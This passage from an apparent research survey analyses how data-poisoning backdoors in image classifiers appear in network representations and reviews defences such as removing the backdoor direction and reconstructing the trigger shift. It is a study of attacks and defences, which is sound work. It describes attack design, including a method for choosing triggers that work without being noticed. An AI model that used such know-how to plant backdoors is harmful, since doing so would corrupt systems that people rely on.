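Most of the increase on GTSRB must come from something other than the gap between poisoned and clean signs. The measure averages over all classes, and only one of them is the target. If the class means have the regular arrangement described above, and the poisoned and clean halves of the target class are as far apart as two different classes, the gap would raise the measure by only about 0.01. The observed increase is more than a hundred times larger.

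Their measure of the fourth tendency supports this. It is the share of samples whose nearest class mean is not that of the class the network predicts, again averaged over classes. GTSRB has 43 classes, so the target class can add at most 1/43, or 2.3 percentage points, to the average. The measure is 6.9% on GTSRB with 10% poison and 16.8% with 20%, so most of the mismatches are in classes that the attacker did not target, and these networks seem to have collapsed less in general.

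For the same reason, the CIFAR-100 result is not evidence against a gap. Two groups as far apart as different classes would raise the measure there by about 0.005 at most, less than the differences between the three networks. A useful measurement would compare the distance between the poisoned and clean means within the target class with the spread around each mean.

Another of their observations fits the two-manifold picture better. On CIFAR-10, the mean of the target class is consistently closer to the common centre than the other class means, and the target class's weight vector is also shorter. We would expect this if the class contained two groups in different directions, because the average of two equally long vectors is shorter than either one unless they point the same way. For two groups of equal size at right angles, the average would be about 0.71 times as long as each group's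 own mean. But the poison also makes the target class much larger than the others, which alone could affect both lengths.

Gu, Javidi and colleagues also fixed the last layer's weights in the fully regular arrangement before training on poisoned data. The attack still succeeded on 90.7% of triggered pictures, compared with 95.1% for an ordinary network. A backdoor can therefore work without deforming the last layer, so the place to look for its effect is in the representations below that layer.

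### Mislabelled pictures without a trigger

If collapse is incomplete, the gap between poisoned and clean samples might be left over from earlier layers, where dirty-label poison still differs from the target class because its images show other objects. Experiments with ordinary mislabelled images help test this, because those images also have the wrong label but share no trigger.

Stephenson and colleagues trained several networks on data with a fraction of the labels shuffled. Their main example is VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They trained it until it had memorised nearly all the false labels, then measured manifold capacity in each layer, using 50 pictures per class. They grouped the mislabelled pictures in two ways, by the false label used in training and by the true class.

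Early in training, when accuracy on new pictures was highest, the network had not learned the false labels. When grouped by false label, the mislabelled pictures had a capacity close to 0.04 in every layer. Pictures with no common structure have this capacity, which is two points per dimension divided by 50 points per manifold. When grouped by true class, the same pictures became easier to separate with depth, even though training was pushing the network to give them other labels. The network classified many of them correctly at this stage.

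By the end of training, this had reversed in the last layers. Capacity there rose sharply for the false labels, whose manifolds shrank in radius and dimension, and fell for the true classes. The early layers hardly changed and still grouped the pictures by what they showed. Stephenson and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by resetting the weights of the last few layers to their earlier values.

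The proposed explanation is that pictures of the same class share features, so their contributions to the gradient add up. Randomly mislabelled pictures share no such features, and their contributions are small near the start of training. The network therefore first learns what the examples have in common, and memorises the exceptions later, in its final layers.

Poisoned samples also have false labels, but they all share the trigger. By the same reasoning, their contributions to the gradient should add up like those of a real class, and the network should learn them as a group rather than one at a time. It could do so before the last layers. In the early layers, a poisoned horse might be among the horses, as a mislabelled horse is, but it would also differ from them along a direction it shares with the poisoned ships and frogs.

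This comparison counts against the idea that leftover differences fully explain the separation. The last layers of VGG-16 could group unrelated pictures that shared only a label, so differences in content do not have to survive. The separation of clean-label poison also counts against it. But Stephenson and colleagues analysed the correctly labelled and mislabelled pictures of each class as separate manifolds. The capacities of these manifolds show that each set became easier to separate from other classes, but not whether the mislabelled "dogs" ended up in the same place as the real ones.

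The same method would suit a backdoored network well. One could measure the radius and dimension of the clean and poisoned parts of the target class in each layer, and then of the two parts combined. The radius and dimension of the poisoned part should shrink well before the last layers if the trigger acts as an object, but abruptly at the end if the network merely memorises poisoned pictures.

Adversarial examples are inputs with small changes computed to fool a finished network. Unlike with poisoned samples, the network has no backdoor and was not trained on these inputs. Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022), in *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, looked at the nearest neighbours of such inputs in each layer, counting only training pictures from the true class and the wrongly predicted one. For two of the four attacks they tried, the inputs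 often had more neighbours from the true class than from the predicted one, even near the last hidden layer. For another attack, which changes every pixel by a small amount, almost all the neighbours in some networks came from the wrongly predicted class.

A misclassified input can therefore stay close to its original class, just past the boundary. The poisoned samples in Granziol's plots probably form compact groups because the network trained on triggered pictures and kept raising their scores for the target class. Misclassification alone would not necessarily produce such groups.

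### Separation in many dimensions and in two

Poisoned and clean samples may separate simply because high-dimensional spaces make separation easy. Zhang (2026) proves a theorem of this kind in *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds*, though it does not concern poisoning. The theorem applies to two random vectors with different means and independent entries, where the total variance of each stays below a fixed limit however many dimensions there are. If the means differ along a direction *w*, the two groups separate along *w* with high probability once the number of dimensions is large enough.

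The proof relies on the fact that if a fixed total variance is spread over *n* dimensions, the variance along a typical direction is about 1/*n* of the total. Each group therefore projects to a narrow band around its mean, and a cut halfway between the two means separates the bands.

Suppose each group has a total variance of 100, spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, and their means are 1 unit apart. The standard deviation in any direction is then about 0.16, so the means are more than six standard deviations apart along the line between them. A trigger that moved every picture by this 1 unit would make the groups almost perfectly linearly separable. The silhouette score would still be close to zero, because typical samples would be about 10 units from their own mean.

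But along a random direction, the gap between the means also shrinks, to about 1/64 of a unit, and the two bands overlap almost completely. Adding dimensions does not help, because the gap and the standard deviation shrink at the same rate. Zhang notes that random directions are nearly perpendicular to the line between the means, and suggests starting from that line and adding some noise. Even along that line, a limit on the total variance does not guarantee a narrow band. If all the variance of 100 lay along it, the standard deviation would be 10, and bands whose means are 1 apart would overlap almost completely.

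In real networks, relatively few directions account for most of the variance, and the entries of a representation are not independent. The theorem can therefore make a flat boundary less surprising when the trigger shifts the mean, but it does not show that one must exist. It also assumes that the two means differ, which is what we want to explain.

A backdoor can also work in a low-dimensional space. In *Backdoors on Manifold Learning*, Kreza, Koffas and colleagues (2024) compressed poisoned pictures to a few numbers each and trained a classifier on those numbers. They compressed the pictures with either an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, or UMAP, which, like t-SNE, is designed to keep neighbouring samples together.

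When the autoencoder reduced each picture to two numbers, a dirty-label attack on handwritten digits succeeded 99% of the time with 5% poison, without lowering clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded up to 96% of the time, but with so few numbers per picture, clean accuracy was only about 50%. Clean-label attacks succeeded less often, 50% of the time on the digits and 70% on CIFAR-10. When Kreza and colleagues kept 128 numbers per picture, attacks worked with smaller triggers and fewer poisoned samples.

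UMAP removed more of the trigger. The dirty-label attack on digits still succeeded 75% of the time, but with 10% poison and a larger patch. The clean-label attack succeeded only about 1% of the time. In the two-dimensional plots, poisoned digits from several classes formed clusters next to or around their original classes, whereas poisoned samples in supervised networks gather in one place.

These experiments compress the images, not a classifier's representations of them, so they do not directly test the two-manifold account. They show that a patch can account for enough of the variation between images to survive severe compression. The clusters around the original classes also fit the results of Huang and colleagues, whose self-supervised features were also learned without labels.

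## The disentanglement account

In the object manifold account, the trigger is another object to recognise, but in the disentanglement account it is a property of the picture, like the lighting or the horse's position, which can change while the rest of the picture stays the same. If a network represents this property separately from the others, adding the trigger should shift every representation by the same amount in the same direction, as in the simplest strong-signal explanation. This prediction is stricter than the manifold account's, and three groups of researchers tested versions of it in 2025 and 2026.

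### Factors of variation

A picture has several causes, such as the shapes and materials of the objects and the light falling on them. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, call these causes factors of variation. The factors tend to change independently, but their effects are mixed in the pixels. A disentangled representation separates the factors.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish disentanglement from invariance. A representation that is invariant to lighting discards the lighting, while a disentangled one keeps it but stores it separately from the shapes. Given a poisoned image of a horse, a network that disentangles would keep both the horse and the trigger. A network that is invariant to everything except the label would discard both, so the poisoned sample would be indistinguishable from a clean one.

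They recommend discarding as little information as possible, because it is hard to know in advance what later tasks will need. If a representation must leave something out, they suggest starting with the rarest kinds of variation in the training data. A trigger on 1% of the pictures would then be an early candidate for removal, unless it helped predict the labels.

### A definition based on symmetry

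*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) made the idea precise. Its example is a small grid world containing one object, which can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour. An object that leaves the grid on one side reappears on the other, and the colours form a circle, so every change is reversible. Together the changes form a mathematical group, which splits into three subgroups, one each for horizontal position, vertical position and colour.

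A representation is disentangled with respect to this split if it consists of independent subspaces, each of which is changed by one subgroup and unaffected by the others. It is linearly disentangled if each subgroup also acts on its subspace through invertible matrices. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) writes the group as *G* = *G*<sub>1</sub> × … × *G*<sub>*K*</sub> and the subspace on which *G*<sub>*k*</sub> acts as *Z*<sub>*k*</sub>.

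The definition depends on how the group is split. Rotations of an object in three dimensions don't split into separate rotations about three axes, because the result depends on the order in which the object is turned about each axis. Some groups can be split in several ways, including ways that mix position with colour. Higgins and colleagues regard some splits as more natural than others but leave open how to find the more natural ones.

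A trigger fits this definition fairly well. Adding or removing a red square switches the picture between two states without changing the horse. Suppose a representation is disentangled with respect to content and trigger, and that changes of content can turn any picture into any other. The component in the trigger subspace does not depend on content, so it can take only two values, one with the trigger and one without. Adding the trigger replaces one value with the other, which adds the same vector δ to every picture's representation, so the fixed trigger shift follows from the definition.

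The disentanglement account does not fit a patch exactly, because the patch hides part of the picture. Two pictures that differ only in the area under the patch become identical once it is added, and no representation can recover the difference.

### What the data cannot determine

Training may not produce such a representation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that an algorithm trained only on the pictures can't reliably find the true factors without built-in assumptions.

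For example, let *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> be two independent factors that each follow the standard bell curve. Their combinations (*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>)/√2 and (*z*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sub>2</sub>)/√2 are also independent and follow the same curve. We could describe every picture by either pair, and both descriptions predict the same pictures with the same frequencies. A representation that separates one pair mixes the other, and we cannot tell from the pictures alone which pair to separate. The theorem shows that any two or more independent continuous factors have infinitely many such alternatives. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even unlimited data would not help. An algorithm needs some form of supervision, or assumptions that happen to suit the data.

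Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. The random starting point and the training settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and they found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without knowing the true factors. They note that real data may have structure that makes the problem easier than the theorem suggests.

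The theorem does not apply directly to a poisoned classifier, because a trigger is either present or absent and the training uses labels. But the labels specify only the class, so the network can lower its loss by detecting the trigger, whether or not it represents the trigger separately from other features. The last hidden layer has a similar ambiguity. If we multiply every representation by an invertible matrix and adjust the weight vectors to compensate, the scores and the loss stay the same. This preserves any flat boundary between poisoned and clean samples, but it can widen or narrow the gap between the two groups relative to their spread. So if training favours a wide gap, the cause must include how training proceeds, not just the loss.

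### Why a trigger resembles a factor

In the red-square example, the attacker adds the square to pictures chosen at random, so the square is statistically independent of what the pictures show, yet it predicts their label perfectly.

Some attackers look for these properties deliberately. Xu, Yang and colleagues, in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, plant a backdoor by changing labels only, so their trigger must be a feature that some training pictures already have, such as a background colour. They look for it with a conditional InfoGAN, a pair of competing networks that learns to generate pictures with and without some feature. The trigger must meet three conditions:

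- Existence: the feature occurs naturally in the training set.
- Separability: pictures with the feature are easy to distinguish from pictures without it, so that the victim network can learn the backdoor from a few examples.
- Irrelevancy: the feature is unrelated to the features that identify the classes, so that the backdoor does little harm to clean accuracy.

To meet the third condition, Xu and colleagues give the generating network the true class, which encourages it to find a feature that varies independently of class. An attacker who wants an effective backdoor and high clean accuracy therefore has reason to choose something close to an independent factor.

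But this independence does not hold within the target class, where detectors search. Bengio and colleagues describe a general effect called explaining away. A burglary and an earthquake may be independent, but if a burglar alarm goes off, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. The label works like the alarm here. A picture can end up in class 0 because of what it shows or because it has the square. If it has no square, it must show class 0, but if it has the square, the chance that it shows class 0 is only about 10%.

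In a clean-label attack the trigger is not independent of content even across the whole training set, because it appears only on target-class pictures.

### How large the shift must be

The last layer's scores, or logits, determine how large a fixed shift must be to change the prediction. Suppose a picture's "horse" score exceeds its "bird" score by 8, and the weight vectors of the two classes differ by a vector of length 2. A shift δ raises the "bird" score relative to the "horse" score by (*w*<sub>bird</sub> − *w*<sub>horse</sub>) · δ, which is at most 2‖δ‖, when δ points in the direction of *w*<sub>bird</sub> − *w*<sub>horse</sub>. A shift of length 4 in that direction produces a tie, and a shift of length 8 gives "bird" a lead of 8. A shift at 60 degrees to that direction would have to be twice as long for the same effect.

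Training pushes the shift past the point where the two classes tie. If only these two classes matter, a tie gives "bird" a probability of 50%. A probability of 99.9% requires a logit lead of about 6.9, which takes a shift of about 7.5.

A fixed shift moves every picture by the same amount, even when a smaller shift or none would be enough. With a shift of 8, a horse that led by only 2 ends up 14 behind. A picture of a bird, which the network would classify correctly anyway, also moves by 8 units. This could explain why clean-label poison separates from the clean samples of its own class. The network needs a large shift to outweigh other content when the attacker uses the trigger, and if the shift is the same for every picture, the poisoned birds in the training set move just as far. This explanation assumes the network has learned a fixed shift, though nothing in the clean-label training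 set requires one.

### One shift and three classes

With more than one source class, a fixed shift can't make all the poisoned samples look like clean ones. Suppose a network has three classes, horse, ship and bird, and bird is the target. The three weight vectors are perpendicular and have length √2, so any two are 2 units apart. Each class mean lies along its own weight vector, with a score of 8 for its own class and 0 for the others, so any two class means are 8 units apart.

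The table shows what two different shifts do to the horse and ship means. Scores are in the order horse, ship, bird.

| Shift | Change in scores | Length | Horse mean moves to | Ship mean moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (8, 0, 0) | (0, 8, 0) |
| Horse mean onto bird mean | (−8, 0, 8) | 8 | (0, 0, 8) | (−8, 8, 8) |
| Midpoint of horse and ship onto bird mean | (−4, −4, 8) | 6.9 | (4, −4, 8) | (−4, 4, 8) |

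The first shift places the horse mean exactly on the bird mean but leaves the ship tied between the ship and bird classes. The second makes the network classify both as birds, with a lead of 4. But each is then 4 units from the bird mean, and they are 8 units from each other, as far apart as clean horses and ships.

This holds for any fixed shift, because adding the same vector to two points does not change the difference between them. No single δ can move both the horse and ship means onto the bird mean unless those two means already coincide. To put every poisoned picture on the bird mean, the shift would have to be μ<sub>bird</sub> − *f*(*x*), which is different for every picture. The poisoned samples therefore keep some of their original content unless the network erases it.

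The residue can be a difference in spread rather than a gap between the means. If the attacker poisons equal numbers of horses and ships, the second shift places the mean of the poisoned group exactly on the clean bird mean, but the group still has extra spread, with a variance of 16 along the line from horse to ship. A detector that tests only for a displaced mean would miss it.

With nine equally distant source classes, as in an attack on CIFAR-10, the residue would be large. The distance from each shifted class mean to their common centre would be two-thirds of the distance between two classes, so the poisoned group would be broader than any clean class. But the compact group in Granziol's plot and the loss of shared information that Li and colleagues measured both suggest that supervised networks erase much of the content. A strictly fixed shift is therefore probably too simple a description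 of the last hidden layer.

### Adding and subtracting the average shift

Researchers often estimate the shift by averaging it over many pictures. For example, *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) defines a backdoor direction as the difference between the mean features of triggered and clean versions of the same pictures, scaled to length 1. Any set of shifts has an average, even if the individual shifts have little in common.

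Researchers can test the average shift by adding it to the representations of clean pictures or subtracting it from those of triggered ones. Subtraction is the harder test because it works only if the original content is still there. Suppose the network in the three-class example erases all content and puts every poisoned horse and ship exactly on the bird mean. The shifts for horses and ships are then different, and their average is (−4, −4, 8). If we add this average to a clean horse, the network still classifies it as a bird, with a lead of 4, so success at addition fits both a fixed shift and complete erasure. If we subtract the average from a poisoned horse, we get (4, 4, 0), a tie between horse and ship.

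Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) did both in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes a vector, called a token, for each patch, plus an extra token that it uses for the final prediction. The researchers computed the average shift in each layer and chose one layer per model for the test. The averages below cover 33 models in which the original attack succeeded at least 90% of the time, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a data set with 200 classes.

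| Tokens changed | Clean pictures sent to the target class by adding | Triggered pictures returned to their true class by subtracting |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.7% | 53.8% |
| Prediction token only | 67.6% | 21.3% |

The average shift was thus much better at producing the backdoor's effect than at undoing it, as we would expect if the networks erase part of the content or if the shift varies between pictures. It may also matter that Karayalçin and colleagues did not tune the strength of the shift, and that the trigger itself distorts the pictures, so even a network without a backdoor would misclassify some of them. Average accuracy on the clean pictures was 82.8% before the trigger was added.

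They also removed the direction from the networks' weights. If *r* is the average shift scaled to length 1, replacing a weight matrix *W* with *W* − *rr*<sup>T</sup>*W* removes the component along *r* from that matrix's output. Average attack success fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, and clean accuracy only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The one clear failure was the blended attack on CIFAR-100. The method does not require a fixed shift, since it still works when the trigger moves some pictures farther than others, as long as the movement that matters for the attack is along *r*.

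*Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) had more success with subtraction. It used convolutional networks, an older and more common design for image classifiers, trained on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB with 10% poison. For each of seven attacks, the researchers averaged the shift over 100 pairs of clean and triggered pictures, then subtracted it at one of five depths in the network. At the best depth, accuracy on triggered pictures came within 1% of clean accuracy in over half of the configurations. The worst result, for an attack that gives each picture a different trigger, was 84.1%, compared with 97.5% on clean pictures.

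The best depth depended mainly on the attack. For the warping attack, subtraction worked best at the third of the five depths and poorly at the first two. Ahlers and colleagues suggest that simple patterns may cause a consistent shift early in the network, while more complex triggers do so only after several layers. The results show that at some depth in these networks, the content survives and the shift is nearly the same for most pictures, but not that this is still true in the last hidden layer.

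### Reconstructing the shift from clean data

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't compute the average shift. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues try to reconstruct it in the last hidden layer from clean pictures alone in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025). Trigger-activated changes are the changes the trigger causes in each unit's activation, so in this layer they make up the trigger shift.

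For each class *k*, they look for the shortest vector *s*<sub>*k*</sub> that moves every clean picture in a reference set at least to the boundary of that class:

minimise ½‖*s*<sub>*k*</sub>‖², subject to (*w*<sub>*k*</sub> − *w*<sub>*j*</sub>) · (*f*(*x*) + *s*<sub>*k*</sub>) ≥ 0 for every other class *j* and every picture *x*.

The formula leaves out the constants *b*<sub>*c*</sub>. For each competing class *j*, only the picture hardest to move matters, so a data set with *C* classes needs just *C* − 1 conditions per class. In the three-class example, if we treat each class as a single point at its mean, moving every class takes about 4.6, compared with 4 for horses alone.

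A backdoor should make the vector for the target class unusually short. If one fixed shift δ sends every reference picture to the target class, δ satisfies all the conditions, so the shortest solution can't be longer than δ. The other classes have no such limit. Iwahana and colleagues therefore convert the lengths to standard scores, which count standard deviations from the average over all classes, and treat an unusually low score as the sign of a target class.

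The experiments covered six attacks at a poison rate of 10% on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, and used 5% of the training set as reference pictures.

| Data set | Classes | Lowest score, no backdoor | Target-class scores, six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −1.48 | −2.35 to −2.92 |
| GTSRB | 43 | −1.52 | −2.66 to −4.65 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | −2.45 | −4.18 to −6.85 |

The target class had the lowest score in all 18 cases. The scores can't be compared between data sets, because a single outlier among *C* classes can't score below −√(*C* − 1). With ten classes the limit is −3, so −2.92 is almost as low as possible. The cut-off for calling a class suspicious is −2 for the first two data sets and −3.5 for TinyImageNet.

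To remove the backdoor, Iwahana and colleagues train the network further on clean pictures and require it to classify each picture correctly both with and without the target-class vector added to the picture's representation. They compare this with a version that adds the vector of a randomly chosen class at each training step.

| Data set | Attack success before | After, target-class vector | After, random-class vectors |
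|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| GTSRB | 99.0% | 2.4% | 4.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 99.8% | 0.4% | 3.9% |

With the target-class vector, clean accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.3 on GTSRB and 3.3 on TinyImageNet.

The random version worked almost as well, so successful removal is weak evidence that the method reconstructs the real shift. Iwahana and colleagues suggest that the random choice sometimes picked the target class, but on TinyImageNet it would have done so in only about one step in 200. Training against shifts towards many classes may simply make the network more resistant to shifts in any direction.

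A more direct comparison, plotted for each unit of a network trained on CIFAR-10, shows a strong correlation between the reconstructed vector and the average trigger-activated change. This supports the reconstruction of the average shift, but an average doesn't show how much the shift varies from picture to picture.

Part of the reasoning behind the method is also doubtful. Iwahana and colleagues argue that the shift must be small because attackers keep the trigger inconspicuous, but a trigger that changes the image only slightly can have a large effect later in the network, as it did in Tran and colleagues' bird class.

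### Building the separation in

Some defences try to separate trigger and content deliberately during training. *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a causal diagram in which the attack is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things appear related. The attack changes both the picture and the label, which links them in a way that has nothing to do with what the picture shows. If the defender knew which pictures were poisoned, the standard correction would be to estimate the picture's effect separately for poisoned and clean samples and take a weighted average. The defender doesn't know this, so Zhang and colleagues train two networks.

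The first trains on the poisoned data for only about five passes, long enough to learn the backdoor but not the ordinary classes. The second then trains on the same data with two changes. One gives each sample the weight

loss<sub>1</sub> / (loss<sub>1</sub> + loss<sub>2</sub>),

where loss<sub>1</sub> and loss<sub>2</sub> are its losses in the two networks. A poisoned sample with a loss of 0.01 in the first network and 1 in the second gets a weight of about 0.01, while a clean sample with a loss of 1 in both gets 0.5. The second network therefore learns mainly from samples that the first finds hard.

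The other change penalises any statistical dependence between the two networks' representations. A third network is trained to tell whether a pair of representations comes from the same picture or from different pictures, and the second network is trained to make this impossible. Across six attacks, average attack success fell to around 1%, and accuracy on clean samples was nearly that of a network trained on unpoisoned data.

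Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that complete disentanglement is difficult. The first network may learn some genuine features of the classes, and forcing the second to be independent of it can then remove useful information. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports a result of this kind on CIFAR-100, where Zhang and colleagues' method had a clean accuracy of 65.7%, against 73.1% with no defence.

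*Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (Stein, Mahyari and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea of separate factors more literally, describing every picture as a pair consisting of a trigger and an object. With six triggers, and "no trigger" counted as a seventh, there are 70 possible pairs for CIFAR-10 and 301 for GTSRB. The system builds on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and learns separate components for triggers and objects. It is trained on only some of the pairs. If the components are separate, it should also recognise a familiar trigger on an object that never appeared with that trigger in training.

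It did so with 97.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 95.5% on GTSRB. When Stein and colleagues used the system to find poisoned pictures in a CIFAR-10 set that was 5% poisoned, it caught 97.2% of them, and 98.9% of the pictures it flagged were poisoned.

Stein and colleagues add a penalty to keep the trigger and object components from becoming too similar, but the printed formula penalises components for being too different. The formula may be a misprint, since removing this penalty and a related one together gave the worst results.

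The system learns from examples labeled with both the trigger and the object, and it works only for triggers in its library. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues requires this kind of supervision. The results show that triggers and objects can be separated when someone supplies both labels, but an ordinary classifier trained on poisoned data receives only one label, which is often false.

### When the trigger is not an independent factor

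A fixed shift in the last hidden layer can produce a source-specific attack, so the trigger doesn't need to have a different effect on each class's representation. In the three-class example, a shift of (−7, 0, 7) makes the network classify the horse as a bird, with scores of (1, 0, 7), but still classify the ship as a ship, with scores of (−7, 8, 7).

But an all-to-all attack does. Suppose the trigger turns each digit *i* into *i* + 1, and 9 into 0. Take one correctly classified picture of each digit, and let *m*<sub>*i*</sub> be the amount by which digit *i*'s score leads that of the next digit. For a fixed shift to work on all ten pictures, we need

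(*w*<sub>*i*+1</sub> − *w*<sub>*i*</sub>) · δ > *m*<sub>*i*</sub>

for every *i*. If we add up the ten inequalities, every weight vector appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the left side is zero. The right side is positive, which is a contradiction. For such an attack to work on every class, the shift in the last hidden layer must depend on the content. The shift could still be fixed in an earlier layer, because the layers in between can combine trigger and content in more complicated ways.

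The role of labels also counts against a simple version of the account. If networks separated poisoned samples because they learn independent factors in images, the separation should appear with or without labels. But comparisons of supervised and self-supervised training by Huang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues suggest that much of the separation, though perhaps not all of it, depends on labels.

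A trigger can also be a combination of ordinary objects, as in composite attacks. A person with an umbrella is more likely to appear in a rainy street than in a kitchen, so such a trigger is not independent of the rest of the picture. The network may also already represent people and umbrellas for its normal task. It could then detect the combination from those features, without learning a new direction that only poisoned samples use.

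## Why the trigger is learned early and apart from the main task

A network often learns the trigger before it learns much about the ordinary classes. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the average training loss on the poisoned and clean samples. For all nine attacks, the loss fell faster on the poisoned samples than on the clean ones during the first few epochs (passes through the training data). For six, the loss on the poisoned samples was almost zero after two epochs. It also fell faster when the attack was stronger or the poison rate was higher.

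This fits the earlier argument, based on work by Stephenson and colleagues, that a network should learn samples with a shared trigger and label as a group. Clean images of birds also share a label, but they have no common pattern as simple as a trigger patch.

Although their average losses differ, poisoned and clean samples overlap a lot. Some poisoned samples keep a high loss, and by about epoch 20 many clean samples have a low one. When Li, Koren and colleagues flagged the samples with the lowest loss as poisoned, many of the flagged samples were clean. They therefore changed the training to push a sample's loss back up whenever it drops below 0.5. Clean samples stay near that level, but many poisoned ones still fall below it. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) also finds that most low-loss samples are poisoned, but that some clean samples end training with a similar loss.

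Early learning could help explain why the representations of poisoned and clean samples separate, since a poisoned sample produces little gradient once the network has fitted it. But the network uses the same weights for clean images, and learning those could still shift the poisoned samples' representations or overwrite the backdoor. The explanation therefore depends on how much learning the trigger and learning the main task interfere with each other.

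### Two tasks in one network

*Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) treats poisoning as a case of continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another and may forget the earlier ones. In their account, the network learns the backdoor within a few epochs and then gradually learns the clean task. When a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger, attack success was 100% at epoch 10, while clean accuracy was 71%. Clean accuracy reached 94% by epoch 100.

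In ordinary training the poisoned samples are present throughout, so the network has no chance to forget them. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues therefore also trained a network on the poisoned set for 10 epochs and then on clean data alone for 100. The attack still succeeded 100% of the time, even though the second stage did not train the network to respond to the trigger.

The two stages are only partly distinct. The first stage also included the clean pictures, and by the end of it the network classified 73% of clean test pictures correctly, so it had learned much of the main task alongside the backdoor.

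### The neural tangent kernel

To explain why the backdoor survives, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues use a simplified model of training. If the weights θ stay close to some starting point θ<sub>0</sub>, the network's output is approximately

*f*(*x*, θ) ≈ *f*(*x*, θ<sub>0</sub>) + φ(*x*) · (θ − θ<sub>0</sub>),

where φ(*x*) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. It records how much the output for *x* changes when each weight changes. A training step on another picture *x*′ moves the weights along φ(*x*′), so it changes the output for *x* in proportion to φ(*x*) · φ(*x*′). This product is the neural tangent kernel. If it is zero, learning about one picture leaves the output for the other alone.

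The approximation becomes exact for infinitely wide networks under suitable conditions. The gradients φ then stay fixed during training, a regime called lazy training.

The kernel also depends on the representations *h* and *h*′ of the two pictures being compared. In the last layer, the gradient of a class score with respect to that class's weight vector is the representation itself, so this layer contributes *h* · *h*′ to the kernel. The activations in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 are never negative, so this product is small only if the two pictures activate mostly different units, or activate them weakly. Low interference between poisoned and clean samples is therefore a reason to expect their representations to point in different directions, but it is not proof, because contributions from earlier layers could cancel a large *h* · *h*′.

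### A bound on forgetting

The first theorem of Zhang, Cheng and colleagues covers the ideal case, in which the weight change during clean training is perpendicular to φ(*x*) for every poisoned sample *x*. The outputs for those samples then do not change. This follows immediately from the formula above, so the important question is whether the assumption holds.

The second theorem allows some interference. Let *r* be the mean squared error on poisoned samples at the end of the first stage, *r*′ the same error after clean training, and Δ(*x*) the change that clean training makes to the output for *x*. Then

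*r*′ ≤ 2*r* + 2 × (average of Δ(*x*)² over poisoned samples),

because (*a* + *b*)² is never more than 2*a*² + 2*b*². The first term is small if the network has learned the backdoor well, so the second decides how much the backdoor can suffer.

We can work out the second term for one clean and one poisoned picture. Suppose both gradients have length 1, and clean training must change the output for the clean picture by 1. The smallest weight change that does this also changes the output for the poisoned picture by the cosine of the angle between the gradients. This cosine is 0 at 90 degrees, 0.19 at 79 degrees, 0.34 at 70 degrees and 0.73 at 43 degrees.

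For whole data sets, put the gradients of the clean pictures side by side in a matrix Φ<sub>c</sub> and those of the *n* poisoned pictures in Φ<sub>p</sub>, and let *e* be the vector of errors on the clean pictures when the second stage begins. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues prove that the average of Δ² is at most

(1/*n*) ‖(Φ<sub>c</sub><sup>T</sup>Φ<sub>c</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>‖² ‖*e*‖² ‖Φ<sub>c</sub><sup>T</sup>Φ<sub>p</sub>‖².

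The last factor is the sum of the squared kernel values over all pairs of one clean and one poisoned picture. It is zero if every clean picture is perpendicular to every poisoned one.

This bound is too loose to explain the experiments. Suppose there are 45,000 clean pictures, all gradients have length 1, and every clean gradient is at 79 degrees to every poisoned one. The bound then allows the average of Δ² to be more than 70 million times the average squared error on the clean pictures. The bound is useful only when the gradients are almost exactly perpendicular.

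The proof also assumes that the network has more weights than training samples, but one step requires at least as many samples as weights. The bound still holds if we assume instead that training makes the smallest weight change that fits the clean data.

Real networks may also be too narrow for the model to apply. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) describes experiments that trained increasingly wide networks on a sequence of tasks. Even in networks wider than those used in practice, the weights kept changing substantially, and the extra width did not reduce forgetting as the kernel theory predicts.

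### The hyperplane

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also claim that if an attack succeeds nearly 100% of the time, some hyperplane (a flat boundary in many dimensions) captures the backdoor behaviour. This hyperplane forms in the first stage and persists through the second. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) interprets this to mean that the network carries out its backdoor by an affine map (a linear map plus a constant).

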